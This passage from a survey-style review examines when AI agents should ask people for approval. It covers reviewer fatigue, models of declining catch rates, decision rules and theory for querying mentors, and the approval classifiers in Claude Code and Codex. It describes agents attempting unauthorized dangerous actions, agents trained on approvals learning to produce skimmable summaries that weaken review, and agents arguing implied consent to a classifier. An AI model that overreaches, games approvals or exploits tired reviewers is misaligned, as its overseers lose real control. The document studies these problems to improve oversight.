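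Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first part to 42.4% in the last, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Per review, the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% and the number of words in them fell by 28%. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%.

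Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, approved more because their workload was growing, or stopped looking closely out of habit. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog but is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

Several checks rule out simpler explanations. The typical size of the agents' pull requests did not change, so reviewers were not seeing smaller ones. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. A reviewer's accumulated experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which suggests that steady improvement in the agents was not the whole explanation.

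Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation for rising approval because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer whose trust in an agent had grown for rational reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is weak because the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection. A careful reviewer has little to comment on when the code is good, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All the main agents in the data were updated during 2025, and the study doesn't measure code quality. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

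An experiment could separate the explanations by giving reviewers equally difficult known errors early and late in their experience. If they caught fewer of the later errors, better code could not be the reason. Anthropic's test used this method within single sessions, so it is stronger evidence of declining scrutiny than the code-review data, despite its artificial setting.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

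Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two reasons that people's scrutiny of warnings in medical software can decline. Cognitive overload comes from the amount and complexity of the work, and desensitization comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly. A break may relieve overload but won't change what a person has learned to expect from a familiar prompt. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of research on such warnings, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and dismissed more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied on one-time self-reports, so it cannot establish that the alerts caused the difference.

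Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the decline with a formula for the reviewer's catch rate after l reviews:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

C is the number of reviews that the person can do before tiring. After that, the catch rate falls by a fixed amount, the slope, with each review until it reaches a minimum, r_min. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the rates are:

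| Reviews so far | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 100% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 40 | 70% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 65 or more | 20% |

Turan applied this to a list of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. Turan had labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning that they should at least need approval. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It escalates the action to the reviewer if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise lets it run. A dangerous action can therefore run either because the guard doesn't escalate it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold means that the guard misses fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer tires from the extra requests and approves more dangerous actions by mistake.

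An example with the values above shows how the two kinds of miss combine. The number of dangerous actions in each escalated group is invented, and these actions are assumed to be spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Average catch rate | Dangerous actions caught | Share of all 83 that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 94.0% | 36 | 57% |
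| 80 | 72 | 64.5% | 46 | 44% |
| 125 | 83 | 48.5% | 40 | 52% |

Raising the number of escalations from 80 to 125 sends the reviewer 11 more dangerous actions and 34 more safe ones. Because of the extra requests, the reviewer is already tired by the time many dangerous actions come up, and the number of dangerous actions caught falls from 46 to 40.

The result depends on a guard that can at least roughly tell risky actions from safe ones. If the guard chose 80 actions at random, only about 53 would be dangerous, and the reviewer would catch 34 of them, so escalating everything would be better.

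Turan's simulation, which used scores from a real guard, gave these results for reviewers with different capacities:

| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve without fitting it to data from any reviewer, and says this assumption directly produces the result that the best escalation rate is below 100%. The model also has no breaks, so a reviewer who tires never recovers, and it treats every request as equally tiring.

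The invented example assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but Anthropic measured a catch rate of only 17% early in its sessions. Multiplying every catch rate in the example by 0.17 would still leave 80 as the best of the three options, but the reviewer would catch only 8 dangerous actions, compared with 7 if the guard escalated everything. Limiting the number of requests would then matter much less than finding out why fresh reviewers miss so much.

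A designer can use a fatigue curve to express lost attention as an equivalent delay. Suppose the reviewer in the C = 25 example has already answered 25 requests, 30 more will follow, and one in 100 of those is harmful. A needless request now moves each later one a place further down the curve, which lowers its catch rate by 2 percentage points. If a missed danger does as much harm as a 5,000-second delay, the expected loss is 30 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 30 seconds, nearly four times the 8 seconds it takes to answer the request. A reviewer with fewer than 25 requests in the whole session would lose nothing. The competence-aware system can't represent this difference because ρ, its cost to the person, doesn't depend on the number of requests already answered.

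### Reviewers who disagree about risk

Measuring a catch rate requires people to agree on what a reviewer should have caught. Turan used language models to simulate three reviewers, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, and had each label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer marked 87 actions as safe, and the cautious one marked 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because Turan gave the models different attitudes to risk, this figure can't show how much real reviewers disagree.

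Of the 34 participants in Yan's study who answered every request, 12 let the assistant buy $12 travel insurance they had not asked for, and 22 refused. Two of them chosen at random would have given different answers nearly half the time. The split was the same for reading private messages, but 30 of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts all of these as actions beyond the task, so a person who read the insurance request carefully and approved it because they wanted the insurance still lowers the measured catch rate. Anthropic's test largely avoids this problem by using a clearly dangerous command, but it therefore does not test requests on which careful people differ.

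### When a yes is partly habit

A planner that learns from past answers also learns from answers that nobody thought about. Suppose that a person reads a share q of the requests and approves the rest unread. If they approve a share t of those they read, then:

observed approval rate = q × t + (1 − q)

If the person reads half the requests, approves 80% of those, and approves the rest unread, the agent observes an approval rate of 90%. An observed rate of 97% could come from someone who reads half the requests and approves 94% of them, or from someone who reads a tenth and approves 70% of them, if both approve the rest unread. More answers would make the estimate of 97% more precise, but the agent still couldn't tell from the rate which of these people gave them.

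The response model needs to predict only the chance of a yes, whether or not the person reads the request. The agent makes a mistake if it treats that prediction as evidence that an action is acceptable. For example, Ou's gateway stops asking about a type of request once predicted approval is high enough. It could then turn a habit of clicking yes into a standing permission, and the person would no longer see the requests that might have made them reconsider.

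The policy-shaping formula of Griffith and colleagues has a related problem, because it gives approvals and refusals equal weight. With C = 0.8, either answer changes the odds that an action is right by a factor of 4. Suppose instead that a reviewer approves 98% of harmless commands and, like Anthropic's testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a command is harmless by only 1.13, and ten independent approvals multiply them by about 3.5, which is less than a single approval does with C = 0.8. A refusal divides the odds by almost 7. An agent should therefore learn far more from this reviewer's refusals than from their approvals.

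People who work with coding agents describe such habits themselves. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another described skipping review when a deadline was three hours away. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour and may have been reluctant to admit carelessness, so careless review could be more common than reported.

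Some of this relaxation was deliberate. In the same survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. An approval log does not distinguish their considered trust from other people's fatigue and haste. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system should not treat repeated approval alone as evidence that the user wants the same decision automated in future.

The effect may be worse if developers train the agent itself on approvals, because the agent can change what reviewers see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training on those approvals makes the agent produce more such summaries and plans, and reviewers then check even less carefully. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever success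 is measured by approval instead of careful checking. The paper bases its argument on related research and does not demonstrate the loop in a deployed agent.

A designer needs evidence other than the approvals to tell whether a reviewer is using judgment or approving out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance. Planted errors also provide information slowly. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 14%, 20 planted errors give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the reviewer answers 50 requests a day and one in 100 is planted, collecting those 20 results would take 40 working days, and the reviewer's habits could change in that time.

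## Deciding when a question is worth its cost

Once a planner has estimates of what a request costs and how often the reviewer catches a harmful proposal, it can calculate whether to ask. Suppose that a proposed action is harmful with probability p, and that a harmful action causes a loss L. If the agent acts alone, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks, a reviewer with catch rate r blocks that share of harmful proposals, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the request adds a cost c. Asking is better than acting alone when:

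p × r × L > c

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing harm (p = 0.01), the harm would mean a loss of 1,000 (L), and asking for approval costs 2 (c). Asking a perfect reviewer prevents an expected loss of 10, so the agent should ask. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful proposals, as Anthropic's testers did, asking prevents an expected loss of 1.36, so the agent should not ask. The break-even catch rate is 20%. With the weaker reviewer, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 1.5%.

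This rule is a simple case of learning to defer, in which a program decides which cases to pass to an expert. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain that the program should pass on the cases where its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query, rather than simply those it is least sure about. An agent that is very unsure about an action gains nothing by asking a reviewer who is just as likely to get it wrong.

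### Good actions that the reviewer refuses

Reviewers also block some actions that should go ahead. If a good action brings a gain G and the reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of good actions, these refusals lose a further (1 − p) × f × G per request on average. With f = 0.06, roughly the rate in Yan's study, and G = 20, they add about 1.2 to the cost of a request, and the break-even catch rate rises from 20% to 32%.

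The agent can also drop the action, which brings no gain or loss. The table shows the expected value of each option for two sizes of gain, assuming each reviewer refuses 6% of good actions.

| Option | Gain of 20 | Gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 9.8 | −5.1 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | 8.0 | −6.0 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches everything | 16.6 | 2.7 |
| Drop the action | 0 | 0 |

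If only the weaker reviewer is available, the agent should act without review when the gain is 20 and drop the action when the gain is 5. Review isn't worthwhile in either case, so that fact alone doesn't justify letting the agent go ahead.

With a gain of 20, asking the perfect reviewer is the best option whenever the chance of harm is between 0.3% and 89%. Asking the weaker reviewer is never the best option, so the agent should act alone if the chance of harm is below about 2% and drop the action if it is higher. Asking is best for some actions only if the catch rate exceeds about 16%, which is close to the 17% that Anthropic's testers achieved early in their sessions.

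### Answers that the agent can use again

The one-step rule undervalues an answer that also applies to later cases. Suppose a robot will make 50 similar crossings, with a 0.1% chance that all of them are harmful. Each harmful crossing still causes a loss of 1,000, a request still costs 2, and the reviewer is perfect. If the answer applied to only one crossing, it would prevent an expected loss of 1, so the robot shouldn't ask. But an answer at the first crossing applies to all 50 and can prevent an expected loss of 50, so the robot should ask at the start. By the 49th crossing, the answer applies to only two crossings and its value equals the cost of asking. At the last crossing, its value is 1, which is less than that cost.

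An answer that carries over to N cases is worth at most N times as much as an answer for one. It is worth less if some of the later cases differ or never arise, or if the agent would notice the harm by itself after the first accident. Wrong answers carry over too. For the weaker reviewer in the earlier example, with p = 0.01 and a gain of 20, wrong refusals cancel most of the benefit and leave a net benefit of only 0.17 per case. An answer must then apply to 12 cases to justify a request that costs 2. If the reviewer never refused a good action, two cases would be enough.

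When to ask also depends on what the agent can undo. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. An agent that writes and sends an email should usually draft it first and ask just before sending. By then the agent has more information about whether the email is right, and the reviewer has a specific draft to judge and can still prevent harm by refusing.

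### Paying to see a reward

When one answer may not settle the matter, the agent has to value a series of questions. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in a setting where the agent always receives a reward for its actions but sees the reward only if it pays a query cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient. If the difference between two treatments is tiny after 200 patients, the researchers have to decide whether another evaluation is worth the money. Such a question is valuable only because it can improve later choices, since it doesn't block a harmful action.

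The simplest version is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the best strategy is to ask for information at first and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't ask in one round knows no more in the next and has fewer rounds left to use an answer, so a question that wasn't worth asking before can't be worth asking now. This assumes that the rewards don't change. If a person's tolerance for risk shifts, as in Ou's simulation, the agent may need to start asking again.

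Calculating the exact value of a question is impractical even in this simple problem. The agent would have to consider every sequence of answers it might receive and every choice it might then make. If each reward is a success or a failure, the agent's knowledge consists of the number of successes and failures for each option. With K options and n rounds, the number of possible combinations of these counts grows in proportion to n²ᴷ. For three options and 1,000 rounds, n²ᴷ is 10¹⁸.

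Looking only one question ahead is easy, but it can undervalue asking. Suppose the agent knows that option A succeeds 70% of the time. Option B has succeeded in three of the five trials the agent has asked about. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to those counts gives B an estimated success rate of 57%. Another success would raise the estimate to 62.5%, still below 70%, so no single answer can change the agent's choice and a one-question calculation gives the next question no value. But there is a one in six chance that B's next four trials all succeed, which would raise its estimate to 73%. With 1,000 rounds left, the chance to switch to B in that case is worth about 4.5 successes on average. Trying B four times loses about 0.5 successes compared with choosing A. If each query costs as much as half a success, the total cost is about 2.5 successes, so the four questions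 are worth asking.

Standard exploration methods fail here in a different way. In one common method, optimism, the agent assumes that poorly understood options are good until it has tried them. Schulze and Evans point out that such an agent plans as if its guesses about the rewards were correct, so it never queries to check them. Ordinary trial-and-error learning also teaches the agent never to query, because taking an action with a query always earns exactly c less than taking the same action without one.

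Researchers therefore use heuristics. Krueger and colleagues estimate how many queries it would take to change which option the agent rates best. The agent keeps querying as long as those queries would cost less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to its current choice. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost.

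In problems with several states, some questions are useless no matter how uncertain the agent is. If every route to a customer goes through the same door, the reward for using that door can't affect the choice of route. In one test environment of this type, methods that valued each state separately did best because they didn't ask about unavoidable states. In another, a long chain of states with a reward only at the end, these methods asked too many questions and did worse than simpler ones.

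Schulze and Evans developed BAMCP++, a search method that simulates possible futures, including what the agent would learn from each query and how it would use the answer. Its policy approaches the best possible one as the number of simulations grows without limit. An earlier version almost never queried in a 30-round test because the simulated agent used the answers poorly, which made queries look worthless.

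On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ earned an average of 60.2 after query costs. A rule that queries each action the first few times the agent takes it in each state earned 55.7, and a version of the mind-changing rule earned 48.5. But on a larger problem with ten states and 50 episodes, the rule of querying the first few times earned 42.9 and BAMCP++ only 32.9, because BAMCP++ ran too few simulations for so many possible futures. Asking about each new kind of situation a few times and then stopping is therefore a strong baseline, though Schulze and Evans caution that it did well partly because the rewards in their tests were all about equally variable.

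### A limited number of questions

Sometimes a person can answer only a limited number of questions. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions during a shift, and the operator can answer 10 requests. Asking would prevent an expected loss of 10 for each of 5 actions, 4 for each of another 15, and 1 for each of the remaining 80. If each request costs 2, the one-step rule would select the first two groups, 20 actions in all. With only 10 questions available, the agent should ask about all 5 actions in the first group and any 5 in the second. Using a question elsewhere would mean giving up one that prevents an expected loss of 4, so the agent should apply the one-step rule as if each request cost 4.

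If the agent ignored the limit and asked whenever the benefit exceeded 2, it would run out of questions about halfway through the shift. If the actions arrive in an even mix, it would prevent a total loss of about 55, compared with 70 for the better plan. The planner needs a forecast of the shift to set the higher threshold, and if it overestimates the number of dangerous actions, it will finish with questions unused.

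Questions also differ in cost and in how much the robot learns from the answer. Suppose that approving a crossing costs the operator 2 and prevents an expected loss of 10, while explaining which crossings are acceptable, and why, costs 6. If the explanation lets the robot judge N similar crossings correctly, its net value is 10N − 6, compared with 8N for asking each time. The explanation is better if it covers more than three crossings. For a crossing the robot will never see again, a yes or no is enough.

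Lin and colleagues describe a method for choosing among questions about what a user wants. The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in its uncertainty, and asks it only if the gain exceeds the cost of the interaction. If five actions are equally likely to be the right one, proposing one of them for approval gives 0.72 bits of information on average, while having the user pick from the list gives 2.32 bits. The list takes longer to read, so the best choice depends on how much weight the user's time is given.

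Information gain can be a poor guide to which questions are worth asking when some differences between actions don't matter. If three of five possible actions have the same result, finding out which of the three the user prefers won't prevent any harm. A question also helps only if the user knows the answer. Users can explain what they meant by an ambiguous instruction, but Lin and colleagues note that asking them for facts they may not know uses up their willingness to answer without making the agent better informed.

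### Turning confidence into a decision to ask

All these calculations need an estimate of p, and a language model's own confidence may be a poor one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed an early method called KnowNo that controls how often a robot fails without relying on the model's confidence being accurate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that replaces a single answer with a set of answers likely to include the right one. The method works as follows:

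1. A language model suggests four possible next steps for the robot. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score, and the five scores add up to 1.
3. Beforehand, the designers collect example situations, mark the right option in each, and record how high the model scored it.
4. They choose a threshold that the right option's score would reach in the desired share of situations, such as 90%.
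5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Suppose there are 99 examples and the target is 90%. The designers rank the right options' scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the threshold. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold.

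If the threshold is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the model might score the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30. Both scores reach the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the scores were 0.85 and 0.10, the robot would use the plastic bowl without asking.

The guarantee still holds when a model's scores are poor, but the robot asks more questions. In a test with kitchen tasks and a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and asked for help in 67% of cases. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, it also reached 87% but asked in 86% of cases. Without asking for help, it was right 62% of the time with PaLM 2. A physical robot using KnowNo and PaLM 2 had a lower success rate, completing 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out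 a correct plan.

A task with several steps needs a stricter threshold. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 50%. Ren and colleagues therefore score each example task by its lowest-scoring correct step and set one threshold for whole tasks. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so the guarantee took a lot of the person's time.

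KnowNo also assumes that the person always picks the right option. Suppose the options include the right one exactly 85% of the time and the robot asks in 67% of cases. If the person chose wrongly in a fifth of those cases, the success rate could fall to about 72%. The method also treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores the cost of a question, so it asks about two harmless options as readily as about two dangerous ones. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains a policy to minimise the cost of running language-model agents while meeting a reliability level set by the user.

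### How well agents know their own errors

Agents that use tools can be badly overconfident, and the type of tool affects how much. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model with 3 billion parameters to state its confidence in its answers. The table shows its average confidence on questions it got wrong under all three conditions.

| Test and tool | No tool | Tool, by instruction | Tool, after training |
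|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 mathematics, running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results contain noise that the model mistakes for support, while a program that fails gives clear evidence of a mistake. Even in the best case, the model was 87% confident when it was wrong. The much larger models that now run most agents may behave differently.

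Training can narrow the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Xuan and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers, with a bonus for confidence in right answers and a penalty for confidence in wrong ones. Across three small models, this cut the average gap by up to 68%, with little effect on accuracy.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

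Even reliable confidence estimates for each step aren't enough to calculate the chance that a whole task succeeds, because the steps' outcomes may be correlated. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives 25%. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

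Overconfidence makes an agent ask too rarely under this rule. An agent that reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time puts p at 1% when it is really 10%. If a mistake costs 100 and a request costs 2, the agent doesn't ask, because it calculates that a perfect reviewer would prevent an expected loss of only 1, when the true figure is 10.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

An agent that starts with no reliable estimates usually has to learn from its mistakes, which is unacceptable if one mistake could be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help at any step. The mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does it. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run. A 99.9%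 chance of safety at each step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a low average risk is not enough. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the run minus the agent's.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation. Formally:

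difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe ≤ K × distance between the two situations

The agent doesn't need to know the fixed number K, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

Their first theorem is that if the share of steps at which the agent asks shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would.

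The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks a question in at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there. With two possible actions, it is wrong about 450,000 times. With K = 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

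The second theorem is positive and requires the mentor's policy to be simpler than that. The agent must know a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be one that an agent could learn from in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. Under that condition, both the regret and the share of steps with a question shrink to zero as the run gets longer. The algorithm combines two kinds of question:

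- It asks at random moments and gives more weight to the candidate policies that match the mentor's answers. This limits the number of mistakes.
- It asks whenever the mentor has not shown the action it is about to take in any nearby situation. This limits the harm from each mistake.

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can shrink because each answer makes a neighbourhood of similar situations familiar, and a limited space has room for only so many separate neighbourhoods. Longer runs require smaller neighbourhoods because small risks add up over more steps. But the algorithm shrinks them slowly enough that the number of questions still grows more slowly than the number of steps.

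### Earning rewards without a second chance

The first paper covers only avoiding catastrophe, in a setting where the agent's actions don't determine which situations it meets next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent must also earn rewards, some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that traps itself in a bad state can't count as successful just because it does its best from then on.

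Their main theorem is that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink to zero. It requires the same kind of simple mentor policy, and it applies local generalization to the probabilities of what happens next. They prove this by showing that, over T steps, the total shortfall in reward is at most about T times the extra risk in the catastrophe problem. Since that risk falls to zero as T grows, so does the shortfall per step.

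One stage of the proof handles a fixed question budget by taking a learner that normally sees the mentor's action after every step and showing it the action only at randomly chosen steps. If the learner would make at most 20 mistakes with full information, then asking an average of 1,000 questions over 10,000 steps, or one every ten steps, raises that limit tenfold, to an average of 200 mistakes. This result covers only mistakes that the agent can recover from, so the full algorithm also asks about unfamiliar situations.

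The share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls very slowly when a situation has many features. The table gives the approximate share after a million steps according to the two papers' bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Number of features | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

These are worst-case limits, so an agent may need fewer questions in practice. The 2025 algorithm's bound on the extra risk also falls slowly as runs get longer. With one feature and every constant set to 1, it is about 44% for a run of a million steps and about 3% for a run of a trillion.

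The authors say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between situations, full information about the current state and a known set of candidate policies, and it takes a lot of computation. The campus robot lacks full information about its state because it can't measure visibility, so it could treat a dangerous crossing as familiar and go ahead without asking.

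The guarantee doesn't require a perfect mentor, but if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent may too. The mentor must also answer every question and follow a fixed policy, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reviewer who becomes less careful over time. Neither paper quantifies the burden of answering a question, so a designer still has to check whether the guarantee is worth the mentor's time.

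### When there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor. At each step it either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining earns zero and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most a fixed amount for each unit of distance from that situation.

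Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts on the first step, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee good results if every situation is very different from the familiar one. The agent can't safely find out whether its policy works there, so it either risks a disaster or gives up all the rewards it might have earned.

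For cases between these extremes, they propose an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows the policy does harm. The region is larger for longer runs, since the agent has more time to benefit from what it learns. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step, compared with the best possible choices, shrinks to zero. As with the mentor results, the guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of features grows.

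This approach suits a robot whose operator doesn't reply, as long as doing nothing is safe. A robot that stays at the kerb loses time, but if it stops halfway across the road, a car may hit it. Before leaving the kerb, it therefore has to decide whether it can finish crossing without help.

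## Approval requests in AI agents now in use

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, mostly use fixed settings to decide when to ask for approval. The user picks a permission mode, which sets in advance which kinds of action need approval. A mode is therefore a ready-made autonomy profile, like κ in the competence-aware system. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code.

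| Mode | What runs without a question | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Approves most other actions one by one |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands | Reviews edits afterwards, approves the rest |
| Plan | Reading and exploratory commands | Approves a plan before any edits |
| Auto | Whatever passes an automated check | Can interrupt at any time |
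| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance | None during the run |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Can interrupt at any time |

In auto mode, the agent acts unless someone stops it. It is supervised only while the user watches, and the mode does not change when the user turns to other work.

Whether Codex asks for approval depends mostly on where an action takes effect. Its commands normally run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can reach the network. According to OpenAI, the "on-request" policy lets Codex work freely inside the sandbox but requires approval to go outside it. A stricter policy requires approval for any command that isn't on a trusted list, and under another, Codex never asks. The user can answer the requests or pass them to Auto-review, a second agent that approves or refuses them.

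Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3, though the ratio depends on the task and on how much the sandbox permits. Cursor, a coding tool with a similar mode, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once.

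### A classifier in place of the user's answer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how an automated check can replace the person's yes or no. The classifier is a language model that follows written instructions about what counts as authorization. Unlike Ou's gateway, it doesn't estimate one person's risk tolerance from a record of past answers. An action goes through up to four steps:

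1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. It suspends broad rules, such as one that permits any Python command.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. The filter answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
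4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorized. In each of these cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

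| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Even a system that blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions can block more harmless actions than overreaching ones, because overreach is rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches. Among 100,000 actions, the two stages would block 83 of the 100 overreaching ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocked actions would be harmless. The fast filter alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions.

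The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent's claims, for example that the user had implicitly agreed, can't lead the classifier to approve an action. When Anthropic included explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on the overreach cases. When the classifier received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Because the chosen design omits tool results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up or invented a name that the user never mentioned, such as "job abc123" in a command to cancel that job.

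By contrast, OpenAI's Codex reviewer also receives relevant tool results and the updates that the agent shows the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) provides some outside evidence on this choice. Adding tool results and current details of the action's target barely changed the overall share of overreaching actions missed, which went from 58% to 59%, but cut false alarms from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied by model, falling from 80% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5 but rising from 36% to 53% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so neither company's choice is clearly better for every model.

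### Consent to one thing taken as consent to more

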